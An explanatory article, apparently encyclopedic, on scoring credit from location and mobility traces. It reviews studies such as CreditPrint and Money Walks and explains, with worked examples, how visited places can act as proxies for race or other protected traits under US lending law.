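# Credit scoring from location and mobility data: proxy discrimination, privacy and the law

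## What a credit report records, and what location data adds

Credit scoring uses data about a person to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan. For decades, lenders in the United States have based this estimate mainly on records of past borrowing. Some lenders and researchers also use location traces, which are time-stamped records of where a person's phone, card or vehicle has been. Software matches positions in the trace to points of interest, which are mapped places of a known type, such as shops, clinics, churches and factories. A statistical model then relates the pattern of visits to repayment. Lenders find this attractive because almost everyone travels, but many people have never borrowed. The practice is contentious because where people go depends partly on their race, religion, sex and income, and the law bars lenders from basing decisions on several of these.

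### Credit reports and credit scores

Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on most adults in the United States. The bureaus, also called consumer reporting agencies, get their information from lenders, debt collectors and courts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal regulator of consumer finance, and its *What is a credit report?* lists what a file often contains. The identifying details are the person's name, birth date, Social Security number, phone numbers, and current and former addresses. The file also covers credit accounts, with the limit, balance, payment history and opening and closing dates of each; debts in collection; public records such as bankruptcies and foreclosures; and the names of companies that have looked at the report. Apart from the identifying details, nearly everything in the file concerns money the person borrowed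 or owed.

Credit bureaus can generally report most negative items for seven years and bankruptcies for up to ten, according to the CFPB's *How long does information stay on my credit report?*, while a good payment record may stay longer. These limits apply to reporting, and a bureau may still keep older items on file.

A credit score condenses the report into one number. Most large US lenders use the score from FICO, formerly Fair Isaac. It usually ranges from 300 to 850, with higher numbers for lower risk. FICO (2026) gives approximate weights for its components: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and credit mix. The weights vary with the rest of a person's file. Income, savings and employment do not count toward the score, although a lender may ask about them separately.

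The address in a credit report serves only to identify the person. FICO states that its scores ignore zip codes and all other geographic data, as part of a policy of avoiding variables that stand in for race or national origin. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) attribute the omission to the law, which they understand as aiming to prevent discrimination based on factors correlated with location, such as race. Under either explanation, scoring from location uses information that ordinary scores deliberately exclude.

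The measured accuracy of an ordinary credit score depends on what counts as default, which means failure to repay a loan within the period the lender or the study sets. Researchers usually report accuracy as AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study for the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab, found an AUC of 0.866 for a traditional score on accounts that US consumers opened in 2018 and 2019. It defined default as a payment 90 days late, a charge-off (the lender writing off the debt), a repossession, a foreclosure or a bankruptcy within 12 months. Albanesi and Vamossy found an average AUC of about 0.85 for a widely used score between 2006 and 2016, with a marked drop in the 2007–2009 crisis, but they looked two years ahead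 and counted any debt 90 days overdue. Neither number is directly comparable with an AUC from a lender of two-week phone loans in another country.

Albanesi and Vamossy also found that the score put 41% of consumers in a risk category that did not match their actual chance of default, and that it performed worse for young, low-income and minority borrowers. FICO says independent research has shown that its scores are not unfair to minorities. It also defends the scores on the grounds that they do not consider race, but a model can omit race and address and still make more mistakes about one group than another.

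### People without a score

FICO scores people only if they have at least one account that has been open for six months and at least one that a lender reported in the past six months. Kambara (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, estimated that 7.0 million US adults, or 2.7%, had no credit record in December 2020. Another 9.8% had a record but no score, because the record had no recent activity (5.9%) or too little payment history (3.9%). In total, about 32 million adults had no score. The CFPB's 2015 estimate, which writers on credit access quoted for a decade, was that 26 million adults had no record in 2010. That estimate was too high because its dataset lacked files that consisted only of deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts. The corrected figure is 13.5 million.

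A thin-file applicant has too little borrowing history for an ordinary credit score, but the industry uses the term more loosely. The US Federal Reserve's overview *Alternative Data* (2025) applies "thin file" to the 25 million adults who have a credit record but no score. Equifax counted 62 million in 2022, according to Zhao and Cochran, because it included anyone with two or fewer accounts, scored or not. A lender that advertises loans for thin-file customers may therefore be serving people who already have ordinary scores.

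Lenders have commercial reasons to want a way to judge such applicants. Most creditors require a history and a score, so a lender that can pick out good risks among the unscored gains customers that competitors turn away. It can also gain "invisible primes", people with low scores and short histories who nonetheless seldom default. Cost has been an obstacle, because a $500 loan repayable in three instalments at 36% a year brings in about $30, too little to pay someone to go through bank statements by hand. Automated models remove most of that work, but Bradford (2023), in *Give Me Some Credit!*, reported that use of such data was still low because lenders doubted that the benefit justified the cost and consumers worried about privacy.

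### Alternative data, financial and nonfinancial

Alternative data is information that lenders use but that credit reports and loan applications do not normally contain. The Federal Reserve divides it into two kinds and favours one of them in its overview, republished in October 2026 as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Alternative Data* (2026). Financial alternative data covers deposits, balances, overdrafts, and rent and utility payments. Most parts of the ordinary credit score have a rough counterpart in this data. Overdrafts correspond to late payments, the size of regular deposits and the average balance to amounts owed, and the age of the bank account to the length of the credit history.

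Nonfinancial alternative data is information with no direct connection to the applicant's finances. The Federal Reserve puts geographic location in this group, along with social media posts, the type of smartphone a person owns and online behaviour. It objects that complex models may pick up variables that are mathematically related to repayment but have "no obvious nexus to creditworthiness". It also sees risk in financial data, since many models that use alternative data of any kind have not yet been through a full business cycle.

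Credit scores have added new kinds of data before. FICO has counted telephone and utility payments, where companies report them, since its first scores in 1989, and it began counting reported rent payments in 2014.

Kesari and Verstraete (2025), in *Stories, Statistics, and the Regulation of Alternative Data*, doubt that a nexus is a usable test. Regulators and industry experts have variously called for a "sufficient", "substantial", "logical", "close" or "significant" nexus, and they think these words mark no real differences. They worry more that people can invent a story for almost any correlation once they have seen it. If breakfast coffee predicted repayment, someone would explain that coffee drinkers are more alert and remember their bills. The same could happen with location data. A weekday trip to the same industrial estate suggests a steady job, which is a reasonable explanation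 to have in advance, but if passing a particular road junction correlated with repayment, someone would have to invent an explanation afterwards. Kesari and Verstraete conclude that testing should settle whether a variable predicts repayment. That seems right, but it leaves open whether using the variable is fair, and they point out that the law forbids the use of race and sex even where these might correlate with repayment.

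Tests of bank account data give a useful baseline for judging location data. When Zhao and Cochran added bank account data to a traditional credit score, AUC rose by only 0.004 in a conventional statistical model. Switching to machine learning on credit bureau data alone raised it by 0.018, so part of what the ordinary score misses is already in the credit file. Their sample included few people with little or no credit history and excluded those without a score, the groups most likely to benefit. Zhao and Cochran expected stronger results with more such people but could not show it. For applicants with full credit files, location data would therefore have to improve on a strong baseline. For thin-file applicants the baseline is weaker, but evidence is harder to get.

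### Four kinds of location input

"Location data" can mean any of four things, and people often carry an argument about one over to another.

A home address or postcode, which the applicant writes on the form, is a single place without time stamps, so it is not a location trace. A lender that scores postcodes treats neighbours who share one alike on that factor, whatever their own conduct.

Merchant location comes from card records, which hold limited geographic information. In the bank files that Zhao and Cochran used, each transaction had a type, a date, an amount, a currency and a description like those on a bank statement. A data aggregator (a company that gathers account records from many banks) had sorted the transactions into 64 categories, such as salary and rent. A lender has to infer where a purchase took place from the description or find the merchant's address elsewhere, and the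 records don't show what people buy with cash. The same file can reveal income and rent, which the Federal Reserve counts as financial data, as well as the part of town where someone shops.

Phone operators keep call records for billing. *The Value of Big Data for Credit Scoring* (Óskarsdóttir, Bravo and colleagues, 2020) includes a sample of these records with five fields, none of which gives location: date, start time, duration, calling number and called number. The study combines the banking histories of over two million customers with the calls of almost 90 million phone numbers over five months, and uses the calls to measure how closely each customer was connected to people behind on their debts. Adding this measure to traditional data raised AUC. The result is evidence about social ties and doesn't show whether movement predicts default. An operator can also log the antenna that carried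 each call, which places the phone within that antenna's coverage area. This may be a few streets or a whole rural district.

Continuous GPS data is far more detailed than call or purchase records, because an app with permission to read a phone's location can log its coordinates every few minutes, even when the owner isn't calling anyone or buying anything. The data can show visits to a friend's house or a place of worship, how long they lasted, and where the phone is overnight. The overnight location usually shows where the owner lives, so a lender that deletes the postcode from its model but keeps the GPS data has in effect kept the postcode. The Federal Reserve names phone permissions and data brokers among the potential sources of nonfinancial data. Data brokers are companies that collect personal data, often from apps, and sell it to others.

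### The two kinds of score compared

The table compares the ordinary credit report with a detailed location trace of the GPS kind.

| | Credit report and ordinary score | Location trace and location-based score |
|---|---|---|
| What the record holds | Loans, balances, payments, collections, bankruptcies | Places, times and lengths of stay |
| Link to repayment | Direct: how the person has handled earlier debts | Indirect: a correlation between movement and repayment |
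| Who collects it | Credit bureaus, from lenders, collectors and courts | Apps and data brokers |
| Can the person see and dispute it? | Yes: a free copy from each bureau every year, and a duty to correct errors | Often not in practice; rights vary with the law and the company |
| How long it lasts | Usually seven years for negative items, up to ten for bankruptcy | Varies with the law and the company |
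| Can the person change it? | Yes, over time, by paying on time and owing less | Only by moving differently or stopping the collection |
| What a refusal can rest on | Late payments, high balances, a short history | A pattern of places visited |

Even where people have the right to dispute a location trace, that right helps them less than it does with a credit report. When a bureau lists a loan that someone never took out, the lender's records can show the error, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires both the bureau and its supplier to correct it. A location trace can mislead even when it is accurate to the metre. A phone that spends forty hours a week at a hospital may belong to a nurse, a patient or a patient's husband, and correcting the coordinates would not help any of them. Credit reporting law already covers more than the three big bureaus, and the CFPB's *A Summary of Your Rights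 Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2025) mentions specialty agencies that sell medical records and rental histories. Whether the law also covers a seller of location traces depends on the facts of the sale.

FICO advises people to improve their scores by paying bills on time and keeping balances low, and a person who does so becomes a safer borrower. Someone who learns that a lender marks down a certain district can avoid the district without becoming any better able to repay. Kesari and Verstraete treat it as an empirical question whether this kind of gaming happens and whether it leaves people with loans they cannot afford. They also cite a CFPB concern that some alternative data is unrelated to a person's own financial conduct and could make it harder to improve their standing. Both concerns may apply to location data, since workers cannot easily change where their workplace is but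 can leave their phones at home.

A US lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send an adverse action notice stating its principal reasons. An applicant can check and act on a reason such as "two payments more than 60 days late." A reason based on location data, such as "pattern of places visited," is too vague for that, and a more specific one might have to name a clinic or a mosque.

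A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids lenders to discriminate. A proxy is a neutral-looking variable that carries information about a protected attribute and so can take its place in a decision. The usual example is a postcode in a segregated city. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, including through a proxy chosen for that purpose, as when a lender marks down visits to mosques in order to avoid Muslim borrowers. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule falls harder on a protected group without sufficient justification, even if the lender has no discriminatory motive. A model that penalised long bus journeys might have this effect if one racial group relied on buses far more than others and the penalty added little accuracy.

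Courts and regulators have read US lending law as forbidding both disparate treatment and disparate impact, but Zhao and Cochran noted in 2025 that the Trump administration intended to end liability for disparate impact. If only disparate treatment is illegal, anyone challenging a location model has to show why the lender chose the model's variables. When software has picked those variables from thousands of possible places, there may be no human choice to point to.

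## Modelling studies: predicting repayment from movement

Most of the evidence that movement predicts repayment comes from retrospective studies. Researchers take people whose repayment record they already know, obtain data on where those people went, and measure how well a model separates payers from non-payers. The main studies date from 2015 to 2020. They are first demonstrations, and each used either a small sample or data covering only a few months.

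### From a trace to a risk estimate

Software first looks for stops in the trace by grouping successive positions that stay close together for some minutes and discarding the points between groups. Each stop then has a place, a start time and an end time.

The next step is to identify where a person lives and works. De Sojo, Lucchini and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing validated standards for Home and Work location Detection*, built an algorithm for this and tested it on 4,599 people who had reported their home and work addresses. It assigns each hour to the place where the phone spent most of that hour. Home is the place with the largest share of the hours between midnight and 6 a.m., averaged over four weeks. Work is the place where the phone appears on the largest share of weekdays between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. The algorithm uses shares of the recorded hours, not totals, because phones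 often stop recording.

The algorithm identified 93% of homes correctly and found no home for 4% of people when a place needed half of the recorded night hours to count as home. Raising the threshold to 90% increased accuracy to 97% but excluded nearly two in five people. Accuracy for workplaces was 84% to 88%, compared with 60% and 40% for two older methods. A lender would face the same choice between scoring more people and scoring them correctly, and the errors would probably not be random. For example, the algorithm would most likely identify a hotel as the home of a porter who always works nights there.

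The software then labels each stop, usually by looking it up in a map database of points of interest. Some researchers skip the labels and divide the city into squares instead.

The labelled stops are used to compute features, numbers that summarise how a person moves. *CreditPrint* (Han, Ding and colleagues, 2020) used six: the number of places a person visits per day, how much that number varies, the entropy of the visits, the mean distance between the most-visited place and the other places visited, the difference in the number of places between weekdays and weekends, and the number of days with any record.

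Entropy measures how evenly a person spreads visits over places. If p is the share of visits that go to one place, then

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all the places. Singh, Bozkaya and Pentland (2015), in *Money Walks*, divided this by log M, where M is the number of places the person used, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. Take an invented person with eight stops, and logarithms to base 2:

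| Place | Stops | Share p | −p log p | Distance from home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 km |
| Workplace | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 9 km |
| Supermarket | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 2 km |
| Clinic | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 4 km |

The second-to-last column adds up to an entropy of 1.75. Dividing by log₂ 4, which is 2, gives 0.875. The three places other than home are 5 km from it on average. Because of the division, someone who splits visits equally between two places scores 1, and so does someone who splits them equally between twenty. Without it, the first person would score 1 and the second 4.3.

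Finally, the researcher fits a model to data on people whose repayment is known. In logistic regression, the simplest common choice, the probability of default is 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose the fitted sum were z = −4.2 + 2 × entropy + 0.05 × distance. The person in the table would have z = −2.2 and a 10% chance of default. Someone with the same distance but an entropy of 0.5 would have a 5% chance. These weights are invented. In a real study, the software picks whatever weights best fit the past borrowers, whether or not anyone can say why entropy should matter.

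### CreditPrint: scoring people by the places they pass through

Han and colleagues had one month of data from a mobile operator in Hangzhou, China, on more than 5,000 users. They divided the city into 1 km squares. They measured credit by whether a user had paid the phone bill, a much smaller obligation than a loan.

They went beyond the six hand-made features by giving every square a region score:

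region score = low-credit visitors / all visitors.

If 200 users entered a square during the month and 50 of them had not paid their phone bills, the square's score is 0.25. A lender that used this score would judge people by who else goes to the same places. Someone who has never missed a bill would look riskier for working or shopping where other people miss theirs. Because visitors to a place often share an income level, religion or race, the score can also reflect these traits.

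Óskarsdóttir and colleagues had done something similar with phone contacts, and argued that lenders should use such data only to widen access to credit. Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, refused to use the identity of a person's contacts because they were reluctant to let friends affect anyone's chance of a loan. The region score goes further than either study, because the other visitors to a square may be strangers to the applicant.

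CreditPrint then runs in two stages. The first turns each square into a list of 32 numbers, called an embedding, which is meant to capture the credit character of the square. A graph convolutional network computes it by repeatedly mixing each square's numbers with those of the squares linked to it. Han and colleagues linked squares in three ways:

- The distance graph joins neighbouring squares.
- The interaction graph joins squares that often occur in the same person's day.
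- The correlation graph joins squares where the share of low-credit visitors rises and falls at the same hours.

The network learns how much weight to put on each graph. It is trained to tell squares with a region score above the median from the rest. Ties aside, half the squares therefore count as low-credit, however reliably the city's residents pay their bills.

The second stage treats each day as a sequence of squares. A gated recurrent unit, a type of neural network for sequences, condenses the day into 128 numbers and can give some squares, such as the destination, more weight than others. The model combines a user's days, taking account of circumstances such as weather and weekends, and adds the hand-made features before it outputs a probability. During training, an extra term makes the summaries of a user's days more alike, on the theory that creditworthiness changes slowly.

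The hand-made features alone gave an AUC of 0.695 to 0.707, depending on the type of model, and the full system reached 0.784. Han and colleagues report a relative gain of more than 10%; the absolute difference is about 0.08. Using the raw region scores instead of the embeddings gave an AUC of 0.732, and averaging the squares without regard to their order gave 0.723. Of the three graphs, the correlation graph helped most. It is the only one that Han and colleagues built from visitors' payment records, so much of the improvement may come from knowing who pays where rather than from movement itself.

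Han and colleagues trained on 80% of the users, tuned on 10% and tested on the last 10%, but they do not state whether they computed the region scores from the training users' bills only. If they also used the test users' bills, the model's inputs contained part of the outcome it had to predict. In a square on the edge of the city with a single visitor, for example, the region score would be exactly 0 or 1, showing whether that visitor had paid. The 0.784 would then be too high by an unknown amount.

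The test set was also small, at about 500 people. *CreditPrint* reports neither how many of them did not pay nor a margin of error. If one in ten had not paid, the 95% margin by the usual formula would be about 0.08 either way, as large as the gain over the hand-made features. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than this suggests because all the models were tested on the same users, but the gap could easily be noticeably different with other users.

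Han and colleagues also did not compare movement data with income, credit history or even the amount a user spends on calls. Their result shows that some ways of using a trace work better than others, but not how much a trace adds to what a lender would already know.

### Money Walks: where and when people use a card

Singh and colleagues used card purchase records, which include the merchant's address. They randomly sampled 10,000 customers of a large bank in an OECD country and took three months of their transactions from 2013. Excluding online purchases and customers with fewer than ten transactions left 9,011 people.

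They based three measures on research into how animals forage. Diversity is the entropy described above. Loyalty is the share of purchases that fall in a customer's three most-used places. Regularity compares the first month with the whole three months. They computed each measure separately over a grid of squares about 11 km from north to south, rings around home and work, hours of the day, and days of the week.

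A model using these twelve features predicted financial trouble, which covered everything from significantly late payment to legal action by the bank, with an AUC of 0.773. A demographic model using age, sex, marital status, education and type of work had an AUC of 0.589. This is a weak benchmark because the bank also knew how its customers had paid in the past, and Singh and colleagues did not test the twelve features against that history. US law also bars lenders from using some of the benchmark's variables, such as sex and marital status, so an American lender could not legally choose the demographic model.

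Half of the twelve features concern only the time of a purchase. Singh and colleagues do not give a separate AUC for the spatial half, but their regressions give some indication of its predictive value. Spatial diversity had little or no association with financial trouble after they allowed for demographics. Spatial loyalty was clearly associated with trouble, with odds about a third higher at the upper quartile of the grid measure than at the lower. But loyal customers were also much less likely to overspend. Someone who shops in only a few places might be careful, poor or without a car.

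Singh and colleagues counted financial trouble during the same three months as the purchases, as well as in the three months after, which weakens the claim that their model predicted it. A customer whose card had already run into difficulty would shop differently as a result, so the model may partly have detected trouble that the bank already knew about.

A replication at a second bank in the same country gave mixed results. Mohammad (2018), *Predicting Financial Well-Being Using Behavioral Transactional Data*, a master's thesis supervised by one of the original researchers, used a year of data from 2014 and 2015. The mobility features still helped to predict overspending and financial trouble, but demographics predicted late payment better. Among the new variables Mohammad tried, the kinds of goods a customer bought were the most useful for predicting overspending. Card records hold that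 information alongside the address, so a lender with card data might not need the address much.

### Types of place: 140 borrowers in Southeast Asia

Tan, Bhattacharya and Phan (2016), in *Credit-worthiness Prediction in Microfinance using Mobile Data*, came closest to the kind of location score that worries regulators. They looked at the types of places borrowers went, using GPS positions that the lender's app recorded from their phones. The loans were real and averaged $265, and the country had no credit bureaus.

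They looked up each position in Google Maps and sorted the results into six categories: residential, commercial, industrial, agricultural, public service, and entertainment and recreation. No position fell into the industrial or agricultural category. On average, 75% of a borrower's visits were to commercial places, 19% to public services such as schools and hospitals, 3% to residential places and 2% to entertainment. The residential figure is implausibly low, since borrowers presumably went home at night. In a dense city, Google Maps may well have returned a shop on the ground floor instead of the flat above it.

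The sample was 140 borrowers, of whom 34 defaulted. A logistic regression on loan terms and phone use had an AUC of 0.7355 without location data. Adding the place categories raised the AUC negligibly, to 0.7363, and slightly increased the average error.

Tan and colleagues then took account of which borrowers had called or texted each other. Their model gives each borrower i a personal adjustment αᵢ and subtracts a penalty

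λ Σ (αᵢ − αⱼ)²

for every connected pair, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Connected borrowers therefore end up with similar adjustments. Place categories now raised AUC from 0.738 to 0.763, and people who spent more time at commercial and public-service places defaulted less. With 34 defaulters, however, the margin of error on each AUC is about 0.10, four times the gain. Tan and colleagues themselves warn that their standard errors may be biased in the network model, and they call the work a pilot.

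They suggest that people who frequent commercial places might be richer or have jobs, and they leave the question to later research. In a study of microlending, Mou et al. found a similarly puzzling pattern, in which proximity to parks, stadiums and bus stations was associated with higher default. It is easy to make up a reason for each of these findings after the fact, which is the danger Kesari and Verstraete described.

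Much of the location data was also recorded after the lender had paid out, and some of it after the loan was due, so no lender could have used it when deciding on the application. The loans began in 2014 and ran for three to six months, while the location data ran from June 2014 to June 2015.

### Movement inside phone records

Two larger studies used operators' call records, which included the antenna for each call. Movement was one of many inputs in both studies, and its contribution to accuracy is hard to isolate.

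In *MobiScore*, San Pedro, Proserpio and Oliver (2015) matched the phone records of over 60,000 people in a Latin American country to defaults on a credit card. Four of their features describe movement: the radius of the smallest circle containing all the antennas a person used in a day, the distance travelled between them, the number of antennas that account for two-thirds of the person's calls, and the entropy over those antennas. A model using these features together with calling habits and social contacts predicted payments more than 90 days late with an AUC of 0.675 from three months of records and 0.631 from two weeks. The study has no result for the movement features alone.

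In *MobiScore*, the features from the operator's customer files performed about as well as the call records. One of those features was a flag for a high-risk postcode, so even this comparison between behaviour and background does not test movement against a model without geographic data.

Björkegren and Grissen criticised *MobiScore* because, for part of the sample, the phone records date from after the period in which San Pedro and colleagues observed default. San Pedro and colleagues defended this by saying that they were measuring stable personality traits. Björkegren and Grissen replied that people are likely to change their calling habits after a default. Their movement surely changes too, since someone who loses a job stops commuting and may stop repaying at about the same time.

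Björkegren and Grissen studied 7,068 prepaid customers of a South American operator who accepted an offer to switch to a monthly bill, which amounted to about $30 of credit. Of these customers, 11% fell more than 15 days behind on payment. Using only call and text records from before the credit began, the researchers computed about 5,500 features. These included the greatest distance between any two places and the number of important places in a person's life, which a clustering program inferred from the antennas the phone used.

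People with a larger number of important places were more likely to repay, but the correlation was only 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in repayment. The best single feature, the rhythm of a person's texting, had an absolute correlation of 0.16. The credit bureau's summary score had a correlation of 0.07, which shows how poor the ordinary credit data was for these customers. Movement may matter more in combination with other features, and some of the models gave weight to distance travelled, but Björkegren and Grissen did not report an AUC with and without it.

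With all the phone features, Björkegren and Grissen's models reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.76, against 0.57 at best for credit bureau data. Unlike the other studies, they also trained models on customers who switched early and tested them on those who switched late, and AUC fell to between 0.60 and 0.63. Detailed behavioural data reflects events in a particular week, and a model can fit those events as if they were traits of the borrowers. When Björkegren and Grissen made the models compare only customers from the same week, one model's AUC held steady, at 0.62 on the original test and 0.64 on the later customers. That range is probably a better guide to how phone data would perform in use than 0.76. CreditPrint had only a single month of data, so it could not have been tested this way.

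### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies address a different question from CreditPrint and *Money Walks*. In *Improving Loan Servicing in Microfinance*, Tan and Phan (2025) used movement data to link borrowers who had been in the same places, and found that the resulting network helped predict repayment at a large consumer finance marketplace in China. They used data from after loan approval because they wanted to help the lender with servicing and collection. The result is relevant to deciding whom to contact about a debt, but it cannot help assess an applicant who has no loan yet.

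*Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features* (2025) tested alternative data on a synthetic set of Istanbul borrowers, with attributes such as device type, online shopping and ride-hailing frequency. Ride-hailing is the closest of these to a measure of movement. Because the dataset's creators determined which borrowers repay, the data is useful for checking software but of little use for finding out whether real travel predicts real repayment.

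*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) argues that Björkegren and Grissen's approach can be transferred directly to East Africa, because lenders there can get the same kind of phone data. It also notes that most research still asks whether alternative data is useful at all, rather than how to combine it with a model that a regulator can follow. Experience in Kenya suggests that transferring a method is harder than getting the data. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of how people in the Kenyan industry build credit scores, describes a scoring company whose first model for new applicants, built on alternative data, performed so badly that it shocked the company. The company found useful features only after it had accumulated data on actual loans.

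### What past loans cannot show

All of these studies have repayment data only for people who received credit. Björkegren and Grissen call this the missing labels problem. A lender that has refused nearly everyone from a district knows only whether the few people it accepted there repaid, and a region score for that district would rest on them. The operator in Björkegren and Grissen's study was unusually permissive and took customers with good, bad and no credit records, but it still chose people who used their phones enough, and the data cover only those who accepted the offer. Learning about the rest requires lending to applicants a normal lender would refuse, as Lu, Zhang and Li arranged in a field experiment.

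Models built on location data are also tied to the places where the data was collected. CreditPrint's region scores apply to particular grid squares of Hangzhou, so a lender opening in another city would have no scores until enough people there had failed to repay. General features such as entropy can be used in other cities, but their meaning may change. For example, a wide daily range might indicate a good job in a city with a fast metro, but a desperate search for work in a city without one. Han and colleagues left transfer between areas to future research.

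Borrowers in these studies had no reason to change how they moved, because their movements did not yet affect their credit. Singh and colleagues expected movement to be harder to fake than a recent payment history, and Björkegren and Grissen pointed out that travel costs money. Both arguments are plausible, but neither study tested them, and a borrower could have someone else carry the phone. A study could test them by scoring people who know about the score and checking whether it stays accurate.

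Only Björkegren and Grissen compared the accuracy of a repayment model across groups. They found no wide differences between women and men, or between people inside and outside the capital, but their margins of error were large. Equal AUC within each group is also only limited evidence of fairness. If a model raised the predicted risk of everyone outside the capital by the same amount, their ranking among themselves and their AUC would not change, but fewer of them would get credit.

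## How a place can stand in for race or another protected trait

A location feature can predict default for two reasons, which look the same in a lender's records. It may pick up something about the people who go to a place, such as irregular work, that makes each of them a worse risk. Or it may only indicate which group a person probably belongs to, when the groups default at different rates for other reasons.

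### Two cases with identical data

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The lender has their location traces but does not know which group each person belongs to. 80% of A and 20% of B visit district X. In Case 1, 20% of A and 10% of B default, whether or not they visit X. In Case 2, 18% of visitors to X and 12% of non-visitors default, whichever group they belong to.

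| | Applicants | Defaults, Case 1 | Defaults, Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, visits X | 400 | 80 | 72 |
| A, does not visit | 100 | 20 | 12 |
| B, visits X | 100 | 10 | 18 |
| B, does not visit | 400 | 40 | 48 |
| All visitors | 500 | 90 (18%) | 90 (18%) |
| All non-visitors | 500 | 60 (12%) | 60 (12%) |

The lender sees only the last two rows. If it refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 15%, it approves the 500 non-visitors, who make up 20% of A and 80% of B. The adverse impact ratio, which is A's approval rate divided by B's, is 0.25 in both cases.

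In Case 2 the lender refuses people according to their individual risk, as far as anyone can tell from X. In Case 1 the 400 members of A whom it refuses are exactly as risky as the 100 it accepts. The 100 members of B whom it refuses are half as risky as the members of A whom it accepts. The feature still reduces the share of the lender's borrowers who default from 15% to 12%, but it does so by selecting for members of B.

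The usual accuracy figures do not distinguish the two cases, since X has an AUC of 0.56 in both. Within each group, the AUC is exactly 0.5 in Case 1, and about 0.53 for A and 0.54 for B in Case 2, but calculating those figures requires knowing who belongs to which group. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the same 18% and 12%.

Many other situations would produce the same data. Let b be the number of percentage points that visiting X adds to a person's risk within a group, and g the number that belonging to A adds. Visitors are 80% A and non-visitors 20% A, so the gap between them is

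b + 0.6g = 6 points.

Case 1 has b = 0 and g = 10, and Case 2 has b = 6 and g = 0. The values b = 3 and g = 5 fit equally well, as do b = −3 and g = 15. With the last pair, visitors default less often than non-visitors in both groups, at 21% against 24% in A and 6% against 9% in B, even though they default more often overall. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and it would mean that the lender was turning away the safer applicants within each group.

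A lender that knew each applicant's group could estimate b and g separately, but it would need a lot of data. With these 1,000 applicants, the 95% margin of error on b would be about 5 points either way, nearly as large as the difference between the cases. Few of the location studies had large enough samples for such a test, and none ran it. US law requires most mortgage lenders to report applicants' race, and researchers have used the reports to find discrimination (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020, *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*). Other lenders usually have to estimate race, for instance from surname and home neighbourhood using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

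Case 2 is also free of proxy discrimination only with respect to A and B. If visitors to X default more often because X has a dialysis clinic and many of those visitors are too ill to work, the feature is a proxy for disability.

### Why deleting race does not help

The lender in the example never had the group in its data, so telling it to delete the group would change nothing. Prince and Schwarcz argue that this is a general problem with machine learning. Software that predicts default uses any correlation that improves its predictions. When the law bars the use of a trait that helps predict default, and no other data captures the same information more directly, the software will reconstruct that information from the remaining data. Removing obvious stand-ins such as the postcode leads it to use less obvious ones, and Prince and Schwarcz mention geolocation data as a possible source.

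Many weak signals together can reveal someone's group. If X in Case 1 becomes a list of places, each visited by 60% of A and 40% of B, and visits to different places are independent within each group, then guessing someone's group from one place would be right 60% of the time. Guessing from whether they visited more than half of the places would be right 85% of the time with 25 places and about 98% with 101, even though no single place would look much like a proxy.

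A model trained on defaults does not explicitly predict group membership, but in Case 1 that is all there is to learn, so its scores would in effect predict it. With the 15% cut-off, the model would approve about 15% of A using 25 places and about 2% using 101, so better data would bring the lender closer to refusing everyone in A. Accuracy would rise more slowly with real visits because they overlap: someone who shops in a district probably eats there too. But a trace can hold hundreds of places, and researchers have inferred several personal traits from movement data.

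Signals that reveal little separately can also reveal a protected trait when combined. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of the language a person speaks at home, which is a much better indicator of whether they are an immigrant when combined with the country they live in. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, describe a boys' school that began admitting girls in a certain year. Attendance alone does not identify a former pupil as a man, but attendance combined with being over a certain age does. Location traces similarly combine places with times. Visits to a community hall reveal little about a person's religion unless they happen every Friday at the hour of prayer. Weerts and colleagues add that some advertising technology locates phones to the nearest metre, which is enough to tell a men's bathroom from a women's.

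### Segregation and past lending

For a place to work as it does in Case 1, group A has to visit it more often and default more often. Segregation produces the difference in visits. The difference in defaults can come from lower incomes and savings, and from how lenders treated the group in the past.

Redlining is the refusal of financial firms to serve particular neighbourhoods because of who lives there. Prince and Schwarcz describe how, after US laws of the mid-twentieth century banned racial discrimination by banks and insurers, many firms stopped serving mainly African American areas while claiming other reasons. Studies of insurance redlining found that it did not accurately reflect how risky those areas were. Later research that Prince and Schwarcz cite found that foreclosures after the housing boom fell disproportionately on low-income and minority borrowers, who more often had riskier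 kinds of mortgage, and that foreclosures were more common in more segregated metropolitan areas. Those foreclosures then appear as defaults in the data used to train later models.

Past lending can also produce Case 2. If a high-cost lender opens in district X and lends to anyone who walks in, visitors from both groups will carry expensive debts and default more often. Visits to X then indicate a real difference in individual risk, but the lender caused that difference.

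### Rival definitions of proxy discrimination

Nearly everyone condemns proxy discrimination, but Tschantz shows that people mean different things by it.

Historically, "proxy discrimination" meant that a firm chose a neutral criterion because it would catch a protected group. The US Supreme Court took this view in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), where an employer had fired a man whose pension was about to vest. The Court held that length of service is distinct from age, though correlated with it, but that the case would have been different if the employer had targeted pension status on the assumption that such workers were older. A 2026 US rule on credit discrimination also covers intentional proxies. By this standard, the lender in the example discriminates if it picked X to avoid A, even in Case 2, but not otherwise, even in Case 1.

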